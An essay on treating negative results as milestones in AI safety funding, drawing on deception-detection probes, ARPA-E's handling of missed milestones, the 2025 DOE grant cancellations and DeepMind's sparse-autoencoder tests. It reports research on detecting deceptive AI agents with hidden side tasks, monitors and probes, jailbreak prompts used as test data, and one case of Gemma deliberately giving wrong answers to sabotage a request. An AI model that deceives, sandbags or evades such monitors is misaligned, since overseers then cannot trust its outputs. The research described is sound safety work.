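# Treating Negative Results and Refuted Agendas as Milestones in AI Safety Research

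## Milestones, negative results and refuted agendas

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm and to notice in time when one is about to. Governments, charities and AI companies fund it, mostly through projects with a budget and an end date, and judge progress by milestones. A milestone is a result, with a due date, that the funder and the researchers agree on in advance, and it usually describes something that works. But careful research also turns up good evidence that an approach to safety does not work, and it is less clear how a funder should count that evidence.

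Suppose a funder pays a team for three years to develop a method for detecting deception in AI models. The team builds the method, tests it and shows that it does not work. Has the team delivered what the funder paid for?

A project with a negative result can still produce all its deliverables, which are the things the team hands over, such as software, a dataset or the report itself. Whether it meets its milestones depends on how they are worded. Suppose a detector falls short of its target at month 24. The team has missed the milestone if it was "the detector catches 90% of deceptive transcripts", but met it if it was "we know whether the detector catches 90% of deceptive transcripts". The wording matters most at a go/no-go milestone, where failure puts continued funding in question. Some funders also set a kill criterion, a result specified beforehand that will end or shrink the project.

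A milestone defined as "we know whether it works" can look like a way to count failure as success, and sometimes it is. A team could test its detector badly, get a null result, and announce that it now knows the detector doesn't work. So a funder willing to pay for refutations has to be able to say what kind of failure it has funded and how much of the surrounding research that failure discredits.

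A funder assessing a negative result may get little help from other researchers. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes a culture that nominally welcomes negative results but weakly rewards them, and proposes a code that would require authors to report them. Navaie also reviewed ten papers on alignment (the problem of keeping capable AI systems' aims compatible with human values). None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. The sample is small and had only one reader, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Still, a funder who receives a negative result should probably assume that nobody else has checked it.

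### How a deception detector works

A language model handles text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property, such as harmful intent. It computes

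p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w and b are weights that the researchers fit on examples they have labelled honest or deceptive, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The hope is that a model's activations will give a lie away even when its words do not.

Whether a probe "works" depends partly on the baseline, the simpler existing method it has to beat. For deception, the obvious baseline is a monitor, a second language model that reads the transcript and rates how suspicious it looks. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, 2026) compared probes with monitors on tasks where an AI agent pursues a hidden side task. It measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probe scored 0.987, and the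 best monitor restricted to the agent's visible actions scored 0.977. The probe's lead in accuracy is small, and the better argument for it is that monitors cost orders of magnitude more to run.

The pass mark matters as much. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 18.9%. These results would have met a milestone of "AUROC above 0.95" but fallen far short of one that required catching half of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

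Scalable oversight is a quite different approach to safety research. It covers methods meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems, for example by having two AI systems debate in front of the judge. Oversight can also be combined with detection, for example by equipping debaters with tools to detect deception, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) mention in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

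### Four outcomes with one name

If the probe misses its pass mark against a fair baseline, people will call the result negative. That word covers several situations that differ greatly in value to the funder.

The best negative result is a refutation, which is strong enough to justify giving up a stated claim. For example, the claim might be that a probe trained on lies told under instruction also detects lies told without instruction. If the team ran a test that would very probably have shown this effect and found none, researchers should give up the claim.

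An inconclusive result is one that would have been fairly likely even if the claim were true, and that likelihood can be calculated. For example, *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to pick out deceptive arguments written by models of different sizes. On models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the probes did no better than chance. Above 7 billion they reached 70–80% accuracy, and on versions trained to reason they passed 90%. A team that could run only the smallest models would have reported a failure. That failure might have been solid evidence about those small models, but it would have been close to worthless as evidence about probes in general.

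An execution failure comes from how the team did the work. Bugs are the familiar cause, but in this field bad labels are at least as worrying. Smith and colleagues looked at an early version of a dataset that was supposed to make models lie. The user asks a biology question, adds that a correct answer will help build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then went on to tell the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan. A model that announces its own sabotage is hardly deceiving anyone. A team that labelled such replies as lies, and marked its probe down for staying silent, would be measuring its own mistake. (The dataset's makers have since revised it.)

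Finally, researchers sometimes abandon an agenda without testing it, because the money runs out, the lead researcher leaves, or the organisation decides that something else is more urgent. Strictly speaking, this isn't a result, but it belongs here because a few years later people tend to remember it as "they tried that and it didn't work".

Only a refutation gives the funder a reason to drop a claim. The other outcomes are also much easier to produce, which is a problem for anyone who proposes to reward failure. A result may also need to be reclassified later. *Did you lie?* (Cooney and Africa, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examined the specially trained models that researchers use to test lie detectors. A fair test requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says, and many of these models did not meet that condition, which made earlier positive and negative findings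 hard to interpret. A funder who had accepted and paid for one of the negative findings as a refutation would have had to reclassify it as inconclusive.

### Experiments, methods and agendas

It also matters whether an experiment, a method or an agenda has failed. An experiment is one test of one method in one setting. A method is a procedure, such as fitting linear probes on a given kind of example, that researchers can test in many experiments. An agenda is a line of research based on one bet about how to make AI systems safe, and it usually spans several methods. In the running example, the bet is that researchers can find what a model conceals by examining its internals.

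A failure at one level of a research agenda need not refute the levels above it, because there is usually another way to do the thing that failed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes for truthfulness, fitted only on contexts in which the model complied, scored near zero in contexts where it deceived. When refitted on a mixture of both contexts, they scored a perfect 1.000 at the model's final layer. The near-zero score was already a reason to doubt that the signal was missing, since a probe with no information scores about 0.5. A probe that scores near zero has the ranking almost exactly backwards, so the signal was present and the probe's sign was wrong.

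It is also risky to conclude from one method's failure that a whole agenda has failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite an earlier study, led by Cooney, that found probes ineffective on models with a hidden goal. They then trained their own probes, including a design that takes in many tokens and several layers at once, on a far larger collection of 163,016 transcripts, and report that these probes are highly effective in the same setting. The earlier finding may well hold for the probes that Cooney's team used, but it was a poor guide to what probes in general could do.

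If one method after another fails for the same reason, or someone finds an argument that covers them all, the agenda itself is in doubt. But a three-year project can rarely show that much. A team can promise to show by a certain date that a particular kind of probe fails on a particular kind of lie, but usually not that a model's internals cannot reveal deception. If a milestone doesn't specify whether it tests a method or the whole agenda, the team may claim too much or the funder may conclude too much.

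### The Duhem problem

The difficulty of tracing a failure to its source is an old one in the philosophy of science. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that no experiment in physics can condemn a single hypothesis. To derive a prediction, the physicist has to combine the hypothesis under test (H) with a group of further assumptions (A₁ to Aₙ):

If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O. But not O. So at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

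A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. Duhem's example is an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarised light. F. E. Neumann had held that the light vibrates parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener deduced that light and dark bands should then appear under certain conditions, found none, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the mean kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis could be kept if brightness was measured by potential energy instead. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer the seat of an illness from the state of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel.

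For the deception probe, H is that activations carry a readable trace of deceit. Testing H also requires assuming that the researchers looked at the right layer and that the training examples resemble the lies in the test. *AgentDecept* adds an unusual assumption, because its activations came from one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it replayed what another model, Gemini, had done. The most troublesome assumption is that the model in the test was deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues instructed Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, which looks like a lie, since the true answer is known. Yet they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim, and concluded that the instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself. When the role was obviously fictional, a single request to stop roleplaying was almost always enough. If they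 are right about Qwen, a detector that does not flag the claim is correct, and scoring it as a miss does not refute H.

Some philosophers have concluded from arguments of this type that social forces, more than evidence, govern which theories survive. In an essay that the editors of Duhem's text summarise, Larry Laudan replied that each version of the thesis, taken separately, is either true but innocuous or dramatic and false. Duhem himself held the more modest view that a physicist may blame the hypothesis under test, but that this conclusion is only as good as the physicist's confidence in everything else. That suggests a team should make its other assumptions as safe as it can before it tests anything. Hollinsworth and colleagues did some of this when they stopped targeting "deception", which refers to intent, and instead targeted statements that the model believes to be false. For training,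 they used cases where the transcript contains the fact that the model contradicts, so the label requires no guess about the model's mind.

### Lakatos on when to give up

Duhem's argument lets a determined researcher blame the other assumptions every time a prediction fails. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, thought that good scientists do this constantly and are often right to. In his account, a research programme has a hard core, which its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust when predictions fail. He imagined a Newtonian who sees a planet stray from its predicted orbit. The Newtonian keeps Newton's theory throughout, and first proposes that an unseen planet is pulling at the one that strayed. When telescopes find nothing, the Newtonian suggests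 that a dust cloud may hide the second planet. When a satellite finds no cloud, the Newtonian suggests that the satellite's instruments may rest on a false theory.

Lakatos judged a research programme by the sequence of theories it produces, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains. A programme is progressive if each successive theory predicts something new and surprising and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the successive theories predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing.

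The test applies fairly well to safety research. Suppose a linear probe fails and its supporters reply that models encode deception along many directions, as Boxo and colleagues found (between 20 and nearly 100, depending on the model). That reply yields a new prediction, which could turn out false, that a richer probe should succeed on tasks nobody has yet tried. If the supporters say only that the test model was not really lying, and cannot describe a model that would be, they protect the agenda without adding to it. This excuse may be correct, as the Qwen case shows, but a funder who hears it a third or fourth time can reasonably become skeptical.

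The test cannot guarantee that a degenerating programme is finished. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, but chlorine's was measured at 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impurities and spent decades improving purification, until Jean Stas, one of the leading experimenters, gave up and in 1860 declared the idea without foundation. Lakatos points out that Stas's measurements were fine. The error was an assumption that hardly anyone had noticed, that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements. In the early twentieth century Ernest Rutherford's school dropped that assumption, and chlorine turned out to be a mixture of atoms with different weights, each close to a whole number.

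Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend argued that such reversals create a dilemma for grant-giving agencies, among others. If agencies cut off degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered. If they may not act on the verdict that a programme is degenerating, it is hard to see what the verdict is for. Lakatos answered that he was offering appraisal, not advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not really escape the dilemma, which remains an open problem. The encyclopedia also describes an embarrassing case in which Lakatos's follower Peter Urbach, with his encouragement, judged the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ to be degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of large IQ gains between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

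A programme manager, who selects and steers funded projects and can recommend ending them, cannot appraise without advising, because they must decide how to spend the budget. But this decision is narrower than the one Feyerabend worried about, because it concerns where the next grant goes, not whether the hard core is true. Prout's idea could be a poor use of a chemist's time in 1860 and still be largely right. Lakatos allowed for this. He accepted that setbacks lead most individual scientists to shelve a programme and move to one where successes come more easily, but he did not take their departure as proof that the programme was dead.

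## ARPA-E: what happens when a project misses its milestones

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, reviews every project each quarter and can end any of them. It pays for energy research that industry considers too risky, and expects much of it to fail. Congress authorised the agency in 2007, modelled on the defence research agency DARPA, and it began work in 2009. By March 2026 it had given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, according to the university association AAU (2026).

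ARPA-E funds energy research, not AI, but its handling of failure is unusually well documented. The agency gave internal data on its first six years to consultants working on *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Most of what follows covers those six years.

### Milestones that can end a project

The law makes ARPA-E's director responsible for ending programmes that are not achieving their goals, and its programme directors (the agency's name for programme managers) must recommend restructuring or termination when needed. According to a 2007 congressional report, which the National Academies quote, the director was to start projects quickly and "just as quickly terminate or restructure" them if they missed their milestones.

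Once ARPA-E has selected a team, the two sides spend about 90 days negotiating terms. They start from the project's final deliverable and work backwards to a series of yes-or-no tests, called go/no-go milestones, which usually begin early in the second year. Teams tend to propose targets they expect to hit, and the agency presses for harder ones. The targets have to be specific and quantifiable. For example, one solar programme announced in 2014 asked for panels that would harvest more than 30% of the sun's energy and cost less than $125 per square metre to produce.

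After a go/no-go review, ARPA-E can continue the project, redirect it, put it on hold until the team supplies more data, or end it. The agency sets aside a project's entire budget at the start, so a team that meets its milestones need not worry about next year's appropriation. When ARPA-E does end a project, a lack of money is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

Some ARPA-E projects are explicitly meant to test whether an idea works. Proof-of-concept awards cost under $1 million, last 6 to 18 months, and are meant to produce the first data that would "prove or disprove" a new concept. Development awards cost $2–10 million, typically run for three years, and are supposed to end with a working prototype. A clean refutation would be a good outcome for a proof-of-concept award but a disappointing one for a development award.

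*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that this way of working suits missions with quantifiable goals and trackable progress, but may not suit an effort to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand it. AI safety has agendas of both kinds. A funder can write a yes-or-no test for a deception detector fairly easily, but would struggle to write one for "understanding what happens inside a language model".

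### What managers ask after a miss

Every quarter, the programme director rates each project green, yellow or red. Green means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed go/no-go milestones and may not recover. In the National Academies' data, 55% of quarterly ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. Only 9% of projects stayed green throughout, so missing a milestone at some point was normal.

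When a team misses a milestone, the programme director and technical staff try to work out why, and what the team has learned. If the target was too ambitious, they may lower or postpone it, or drop it if the team is unlikely to reach it before the project ends. If a team meets its milestones easily, the director may decide that they were not ambitious enough and make the later ones harder.

At least 45% of projects had a milestone changed in this way. The true figure is probably higher, because the agency's database recorded only the creation and deletion of milestones, and staff sometimes rewrote a target without deleting the old one. Projects also gained $0.2 million and half a year on average.

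Some of these changes were clearly sensible. Smart Wires, a company developing devices to steer power around the electricity grid, lost the partner that was writing its software. The National Academies recount that ARPA-E met with the team and rewrote every milestone that involved the software. The devices later ran for 21 months on a working grid in Tennessee. Losing the partner was not evidence against the idea, and holding the team to the original milestones would have treated it as evidence.

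But flexible milestones make it harder to learn from failure. If ARPA-E deletes a milestone because the team found that nobody could reach it in the time available, that is a negative result, and perhaps a useful one, but the database doesn't distinguish it from other deletions. The National Academies ran into this problem when they considered whether changing milestones affects a project's ratings. They said the agency would need a detailed record of why each milestone had changed to answer that question. A funder that wants to count refutations needs the same record. Without it, a team can miss its target, negotiate an easier one, and finish with a green rating and no record of what it disproved.

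### How often ARPA-E ends a project

The Academies' report counts 25 early terminations but gives inconsistent totals for the projects they came from. One passage gives 440 completed projects, which would make the termination rate 5.7%. Another says that ARPA-E had completed only 234 of the 471 projects it had begun by the end of 2015, which would make the rate 10.7%.

The 440 figure is most likely the number of projects funded, not the number completed. An appendix by the National Academies describes it as the number funded as of September 2015. The agency's acting director also counted funded projects in early 2014, when she said that 18 of the 362 funded to date had been terminated, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*.

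If so, 5.7% underestimates the share of projects ARPA-E eventually ends, because many of the 440 were still running and could fail later. The 10.7% figure is probably too high, because cancelled projects finish sooner than others and so are over-represented among the finished ones. The real rate for those years was probably between the two. Either figure would be modest for an agency that Congress set up to take risks and end failures quickly.

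All but three of the terminated projects were red at the end. The converse does not hold, because 39% of projects were red at some point and most of those were not terminated. The Academies' table of how ratings changed from one quarter to the next gives some idea of what happened to them:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
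| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

Projects tended to keep the same rating from one quarter to the next, but those rated red often improved. If ARPA-E had automatically ended every project after two red quarters in a row, 34% of the projects it ended would otherwise have left red in the next quarter (29% to yellow and 5% to green), assuming the rates in the table held regardless of a project's history. Under the same assumption, a spell in red would last about three quarters on average (1 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 2.9), so the rule would often have ended projects before a typical spell was over.

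The rule would also have been much harsher than ARPA-E was. If 39% of projects turned red at some point, and 66% of those were red again a quarter later, the rule would have ended about 26% of all projects, at least twice as many as the agency did.

The 34% does not, however, measure the share of good projects that such a rule would end. A project in its second red quarter is probably in deeper trouble than the average red project. The table also has no column for termination, so it seems to leave out the projects that managers gave up on. And a project can leave red without succeeding if its programme director agrees to an easier milestone.

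The Academies defend the lack of an automatic rule on practical grounds. A lead researcher might fall ill or have a family emergency, and a strict rule could then end a project for reasons unrelated to the technology. Some projects recovered from consecutive red quarters and ran to full term. The Academies also cite the economist Gustavo Manso's theory that exploratory research needs tolerance for failure. These are good reasons not to end a project based on its colour code alone, but they would also justify a lot of procrastination, so it matters whether managers use their discretion well.

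### Do managers cut the right projects?

The best evidence comes from Goldstein and Kearney, the Academies' two consultants. In *Know when to fold ‘em* (2020), they used ARPA-E's internal data to study its decisions to abandon, shrink or expand projects. They found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Azoulay and colleagues, a group that includes both consultants, add that ARPA-E expanded budgets and timelines more often than it cut them, but was far more likely to terminate projects that had missed major milestones.

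Goldstein and Kearney also compared projects that ARPA-E had cut back with projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. The reduced projects were less likely to produce research outputs in the short term. This could mean that managers were good at spotting weak projects, or that the cuts themselves did damage, since a team that planned for three years and gets two may have little ready to publish. If the outputs are things like papers and patents, a project that cleanly refuted an idea and then stopped could easily count as unproductive.

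Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management and a willingness to take risks at the outset can together make public research funding more productive. That seems plausible, but the studies are not independent of one another. Of the four people who wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research*, two sat on the Academies' committee and two were its consultants.

Some evidence also supports leaving researchers alone. Azoulay and colleagues cite an earlier study in which biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who could change direction freely, published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants had predefined aims. They reply that ARPA-E moves the freedom to explore from the researcher to the programme director, who designs the programme, picks the projects and can tolerate failures among them. The agency therefore depends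 heavily on its programme directors' understanding of the work, which is sometimes lacking.

### A project that ended early

The National Academies' most detailed account of a cancellation concerns a single project at General Electric (GE). In January 2011 GE began work on smaller magnetic parts for power converters, which change electricity from one form to another. These parts are usually the largest in a converter, and manufacturers commonly make them from ferrite, a cheap iron-based ceramic. GE had identified another iron-based material with up to four times the magnetic capability. It planned to use an ARPA-E award of $811,520 to show that it could deposit this material from vapour as a thick film.

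The plan assumed that GE had a working deposition reactor, but getting it running took considerable unplanned effort, and by then the team could not catch up. Overcoming the technical problems would have cost about twice as much as expected. ARPA-E's own team knew semiconductor devices better than materials science, and could not find a solution that fit the time and money available. GE and the agency agreed to end the project after 15 months, three months early.

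The Academies say that the project "can be viewed as a success in several ways", because it advanced the technology and ended without wasting more money. Stopping was sensible, but GE had not refuted anything about the material. The Academies attribute the failure to cost, not to a physical limit, and think further work would be worthwhile if the cost came down. In the terms used earlier, this was largely an execution failure, and the reactor was one of the extra assumptions that, on Duhem's account, can be at fault when a prediction fails. A funder should be glad to have saved three months of spending, but should not record that thick-film magnets don't work.

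ARPA-E can end individual projects without giving up on their goal, partly because it usually groups projects into programmes that share a technical goal. Its SWITCHES programme, for example, funded 14 projects on power electronics made from materials other than silicon. Eleven used gallium nitride, two used diamond and one used silicon carbide. ARPA-E cancelled two of the 14 within two years and kept the others going.

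### Keeping a record of what does not work

The National Academies held that a funder can count a refutation as a success. They listed a demonstration that "particular technological pathways should not be pursued" among outcomes as important as getting a product to market. They also noted that ARPA-E was accumulating a lot of knowledge about what does not work, and that this would help later researchers only if someone wrote it down properly.

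So they recommended that programme directors compile a repository of lessons from all projects, including negative outcomes. They suggested that ARPA-E might require each team to document what had failed as a condition of funding. The agency could then publish an annual summary for other scientists and keep a fuller version, including companies' confidential information, for its own programme directors.

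It is unclear whether ARPA-E ever followed this advice. The proposal would cost little compared with the research itself, and it would fix much of the problem with deleted milestones. But it might be unpopular with companies seeking investors, which have little reason to want an official document explaining what they could not do, even with the confidential parts removed.

### The Energy Department's 2025 cancellations

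In 2025 the Department of Energy ended a large number of awards in a very different way. On 1 October the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced that the government was cancelling nearly $8 billion of clean-energy funding. The department cancelled 321 awards worth about $7.56 billion, according to *Continued uncertainty*, an overview by the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), an environmental group. But one of CATF's tables lists 340 awards, and the department's press release listed 315, according to PV Tech's *US court rules DOE cancellation of US$7.5 billion of clean energy grants* (2026).

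Newsmax's *Court Says WH Illegally Blocked Billions in Clean Energy Grants* (2026) reported that the department said it had reviewed the projects and found that they did not adequately advance the nation's energy needs or were not economically viable. Those would be respectable reasons for ending a project, but the canceled projects were in 16 states that had all voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. Similar projects in Republican-led states, including hydrogen hubs in Texas and West Virginia, appeared to have been spared.

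Some recipients sued. In January 2026 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the department had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The government had admitted in court that a primary factor in choosing which grants to end was whether the recipient was in a "Blue State". Mehta found no plausible connection between the department's priorities and where it had made cuts. A spokesman disagreed with the ruling and said the department had evaluated the awards individually.

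The judge ruled on only seven grants, worth about $27.5 million (Anews, *US judge blocks Trump move to cancel $27.5M in clean-energy grants*, 2026), although several headlines implied that he had struck down all $7.5 billion of cancellations. In June a judge overturned the cancellation of another $82.1 million for 11 projects in five states (DiGangi, *Judge overturns DOE’s cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*, 2026).

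In July the government went further and acknowledged in a court filing that it had ended grants "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state", according to ABC News' *Trump administration admits grants for clean energy were canceled based on politics* (2026). Thomas (2026) reported in *Energy Department pulled grant money from states that didn't vote for Trump* that the filing concerned nearly 300 grants.

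An opinion piece in C3 News Mag called the cancellations a likely course correction, arguing that some of the grants were industrial policy, in which the government steers private investment towards favoured and typically more mature industries. This argument about what governments should fund could be correct even though the department chose its targets unlawfully. But neither the argument nor the court rulings are evidence about whether any particular technology works, since a judge can find that the government had no lawful reason to end a project without finding that the project was any good.

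As sources of lessons, these projects therefore belong with the agendas that people abandoned without testing, although the official explanation, that they "did not meet the standards", sounds like a test result. ARPA-E's terminations are easier to interpret because the agency and the team agreed in advance on the milestone that the team later missed.

Many of the cancellations remain unresolved. According to Latitude Media, six months after the October announcement the department had formally withdrawn the money from just 30 projects, most of them from an earlier round of cancellations in May, and few recipients who disputed their terminations had received a response. Sublime Systems, a company developing low-carbon cement, laid off two-thirds of its staff while waiting to hear about an $87 million grant. In April 2026 the department sent Congress a list of 1,951 awards that it meant to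 "retain/modify". By CATF's count, that still left 364 awards from the two October lists unresolved.

Congress has since told the department to follow its published procedures when it ends awards. That may help with a problem any funder with go/no-go milestones would face after an episode like this. A team that accepts such a milestone agrees to lose its funding if the result is bad, and expects in return to keep it if the result is good. If the team doubts that a good result will protect its funding, it has much less reason to accept the milestone or to report a bad result candidly.

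## Sparse autoencoders: Google DeepMind tests its own research programme

In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool in which it had invested heavily, and found that a much simpler method did better. The team then cut back its work on SAEs, although no outside funder had set it a milestone. An SAE breaks a model's activations down into parts that people can hopefully understand. SAEs were then a leading method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internals of AI models to try to work out how they produce their answers.

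### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers originally hoped to understand neural networks by studying individual neurons, the units inside a layer that, in a language model, each output one number per token. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons and uses each neuron in many combinations.

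An SAE is a second neural network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the list of activations h at one layer and one token, and computes

z = f(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The entries of z are called latents, and there are many more of them than there are numbers in h. The function f sets every latent below a certain threshold to zero. The second line then tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents that remain. Researchers fit E, b, D and c, along with the thresholds, by minimising the loss

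‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where the first term is the reconstruction error and ‖z‖₀ is the number of latents that are not zero. The constant λ sets the price of each active latent, so the SAE has to describe the activations accurately while using few latents. (Some earlier versions penalised the total size of the latents instead of their number.) One SAE that appears later in this section has about 131,000 latents, of which about 114 are active on a typical token.

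Each latent contributes one fixed direction to the reconstruction. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model read them and write a label.

SAEs appealed to researchers because nobody has to specify in advance what to look for. A linear probe for deception needs labelled examples of deception and can find only deception. An SAE needs no labels, so it might find concepts that nobody had thought of. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Some researchers hoped eventually to list everything that a large model represents and check the list for anything dangerous. Tens of millions of dollars went into the field, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability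 Techniques*.

However, no one knows which concepts a language model really uses, so researchers could not check whether an SAE had found the right ones. They mostly judged an SAE by how accurately and sparsely it reconstructed activations, which is roughly what the training optimises. An SAE could score well on both measures and still be useless.

### A test that did not mention interpretability

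Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a model that only pretends to be aligned, they should already let researchers do something new. So the team looked for an objectively scored task that would matter even to people with no interest in interpretability, and on which SAEs might plausibly have an edge. The team would take it as a good sign if SAEs beat well-built simple methods, or came close to matching them while working in a substantially different way.

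The Google DeepMind researchers chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that contained unfamiliar jailbreaks. A jailbreak is text designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Each prompt's label depended only on what the user wanted, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

An SAE's latents cannot contain more information about the prompt than the activations they come from, so any advantage of probing the latents had to come from simplicity. A dense probe, which is a linear probe that uses every number in h, can easily fit accidental patterns in its training examples. The team expected a probe restricted to a few latents to rely on a few relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, and so to work better on new kinds of prompts.

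For training, the team took harmful prompts from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts, such as an instruction to play a character who acts out the request. They also made prompts that only looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a harmful text. This gave them 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds.

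The main test used 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which differed systematically from the training data. They came from other datasets, including one of innocent prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and used two jailbreaks and two harmless disguises that were absent from the training data. When jailbreaks differed in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder.

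The team used Gemma 2 9B, Google's open model with 9 billion parameters. They read its activations at layer 20, where the probes worked most reliably.

### What the team found

The dense probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single latent were much worse and couldn't fit the training examples, although the best of them came close to the dense probe in some cases after the team retrained the SAE. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted the training set and were nearly perfect on fresh examples of the same kinds, but they did worse out of distribution, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

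The post is less clear about how much worse these probes were. Its summary describes their out-of-distribution performance as "distinctly worse", but according to its results section, using five or more latents largely closed the gap to the dense probe. These descriptions are compatible if the remaining gap was small but consistent.

The team also trained dense probes on ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, to see whether the SAE had discarded relevant information. The table gives the dense probe's AUROC on the original activations, then the drop in AUROC when the probe used a reconstruction instead.

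| | Training | Validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on the original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Fall with the original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fall with the SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the drop was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. A team that tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE kept nearly everything that mattered.

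The bottom row comes from an attempt to improve the SAEs. The team had trained the original ones on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the chat model's replies. It suspected that they had missed concepts specific to chat, which would have made the comparison unfair. So it trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data, and separately fine-tuned the old ones on it. The two approaches worked about equally well, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Further variations made no significant difference, including resetting some of the latents so that they could learn new concepts and adding prompts from the probing task to the SAE's training data.

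SAEs did help find faults in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. It removed this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison. This probably helped the dense probe, which beat the SAE and would otherwise have learned to rely on those differences. Smith and colleagues admit that this makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, though they think they could have found the faults in other ways given more time.

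These details make the negative result much more informative than a bare report that SAEs had failed. Gemma's activations contained the information, because the dense probe found it. The most obvious alternative explanation, that the SAEs had seen the wrong kind of text, accounted for only about half the shortfall. The team also volunteered a success for the method it was about to drop, so it is probably not hiding others. The main weakness is that the dense probe scored so high that the SAE probes could have matched it but had almost no room to beat it.

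### The same question on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs much more widely. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, and tested probes on Gemma 2 9B. They repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind post, so the two studies are not fully independent.

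Trying many versions of a new method and reporting only the best test score can easily make the method look good. To avoid this, the researchers imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of five ordinary methods, ranging from logistic regression (the usual way to fit a linear probe) to small neural networks. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and scores it on separate test data. The researchers ran this procedure with and without SAE probes in the quiver. If SAEs were useful, adding the probes should have raised the test scores.

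With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the overall score was slightly lower than it would have been without SAE probes. This was not very surprising, since dense probes leave little room for improvement when data is plentiful. So the researchers tried conditions that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one answer to as little as 5% of cases, and randomly flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

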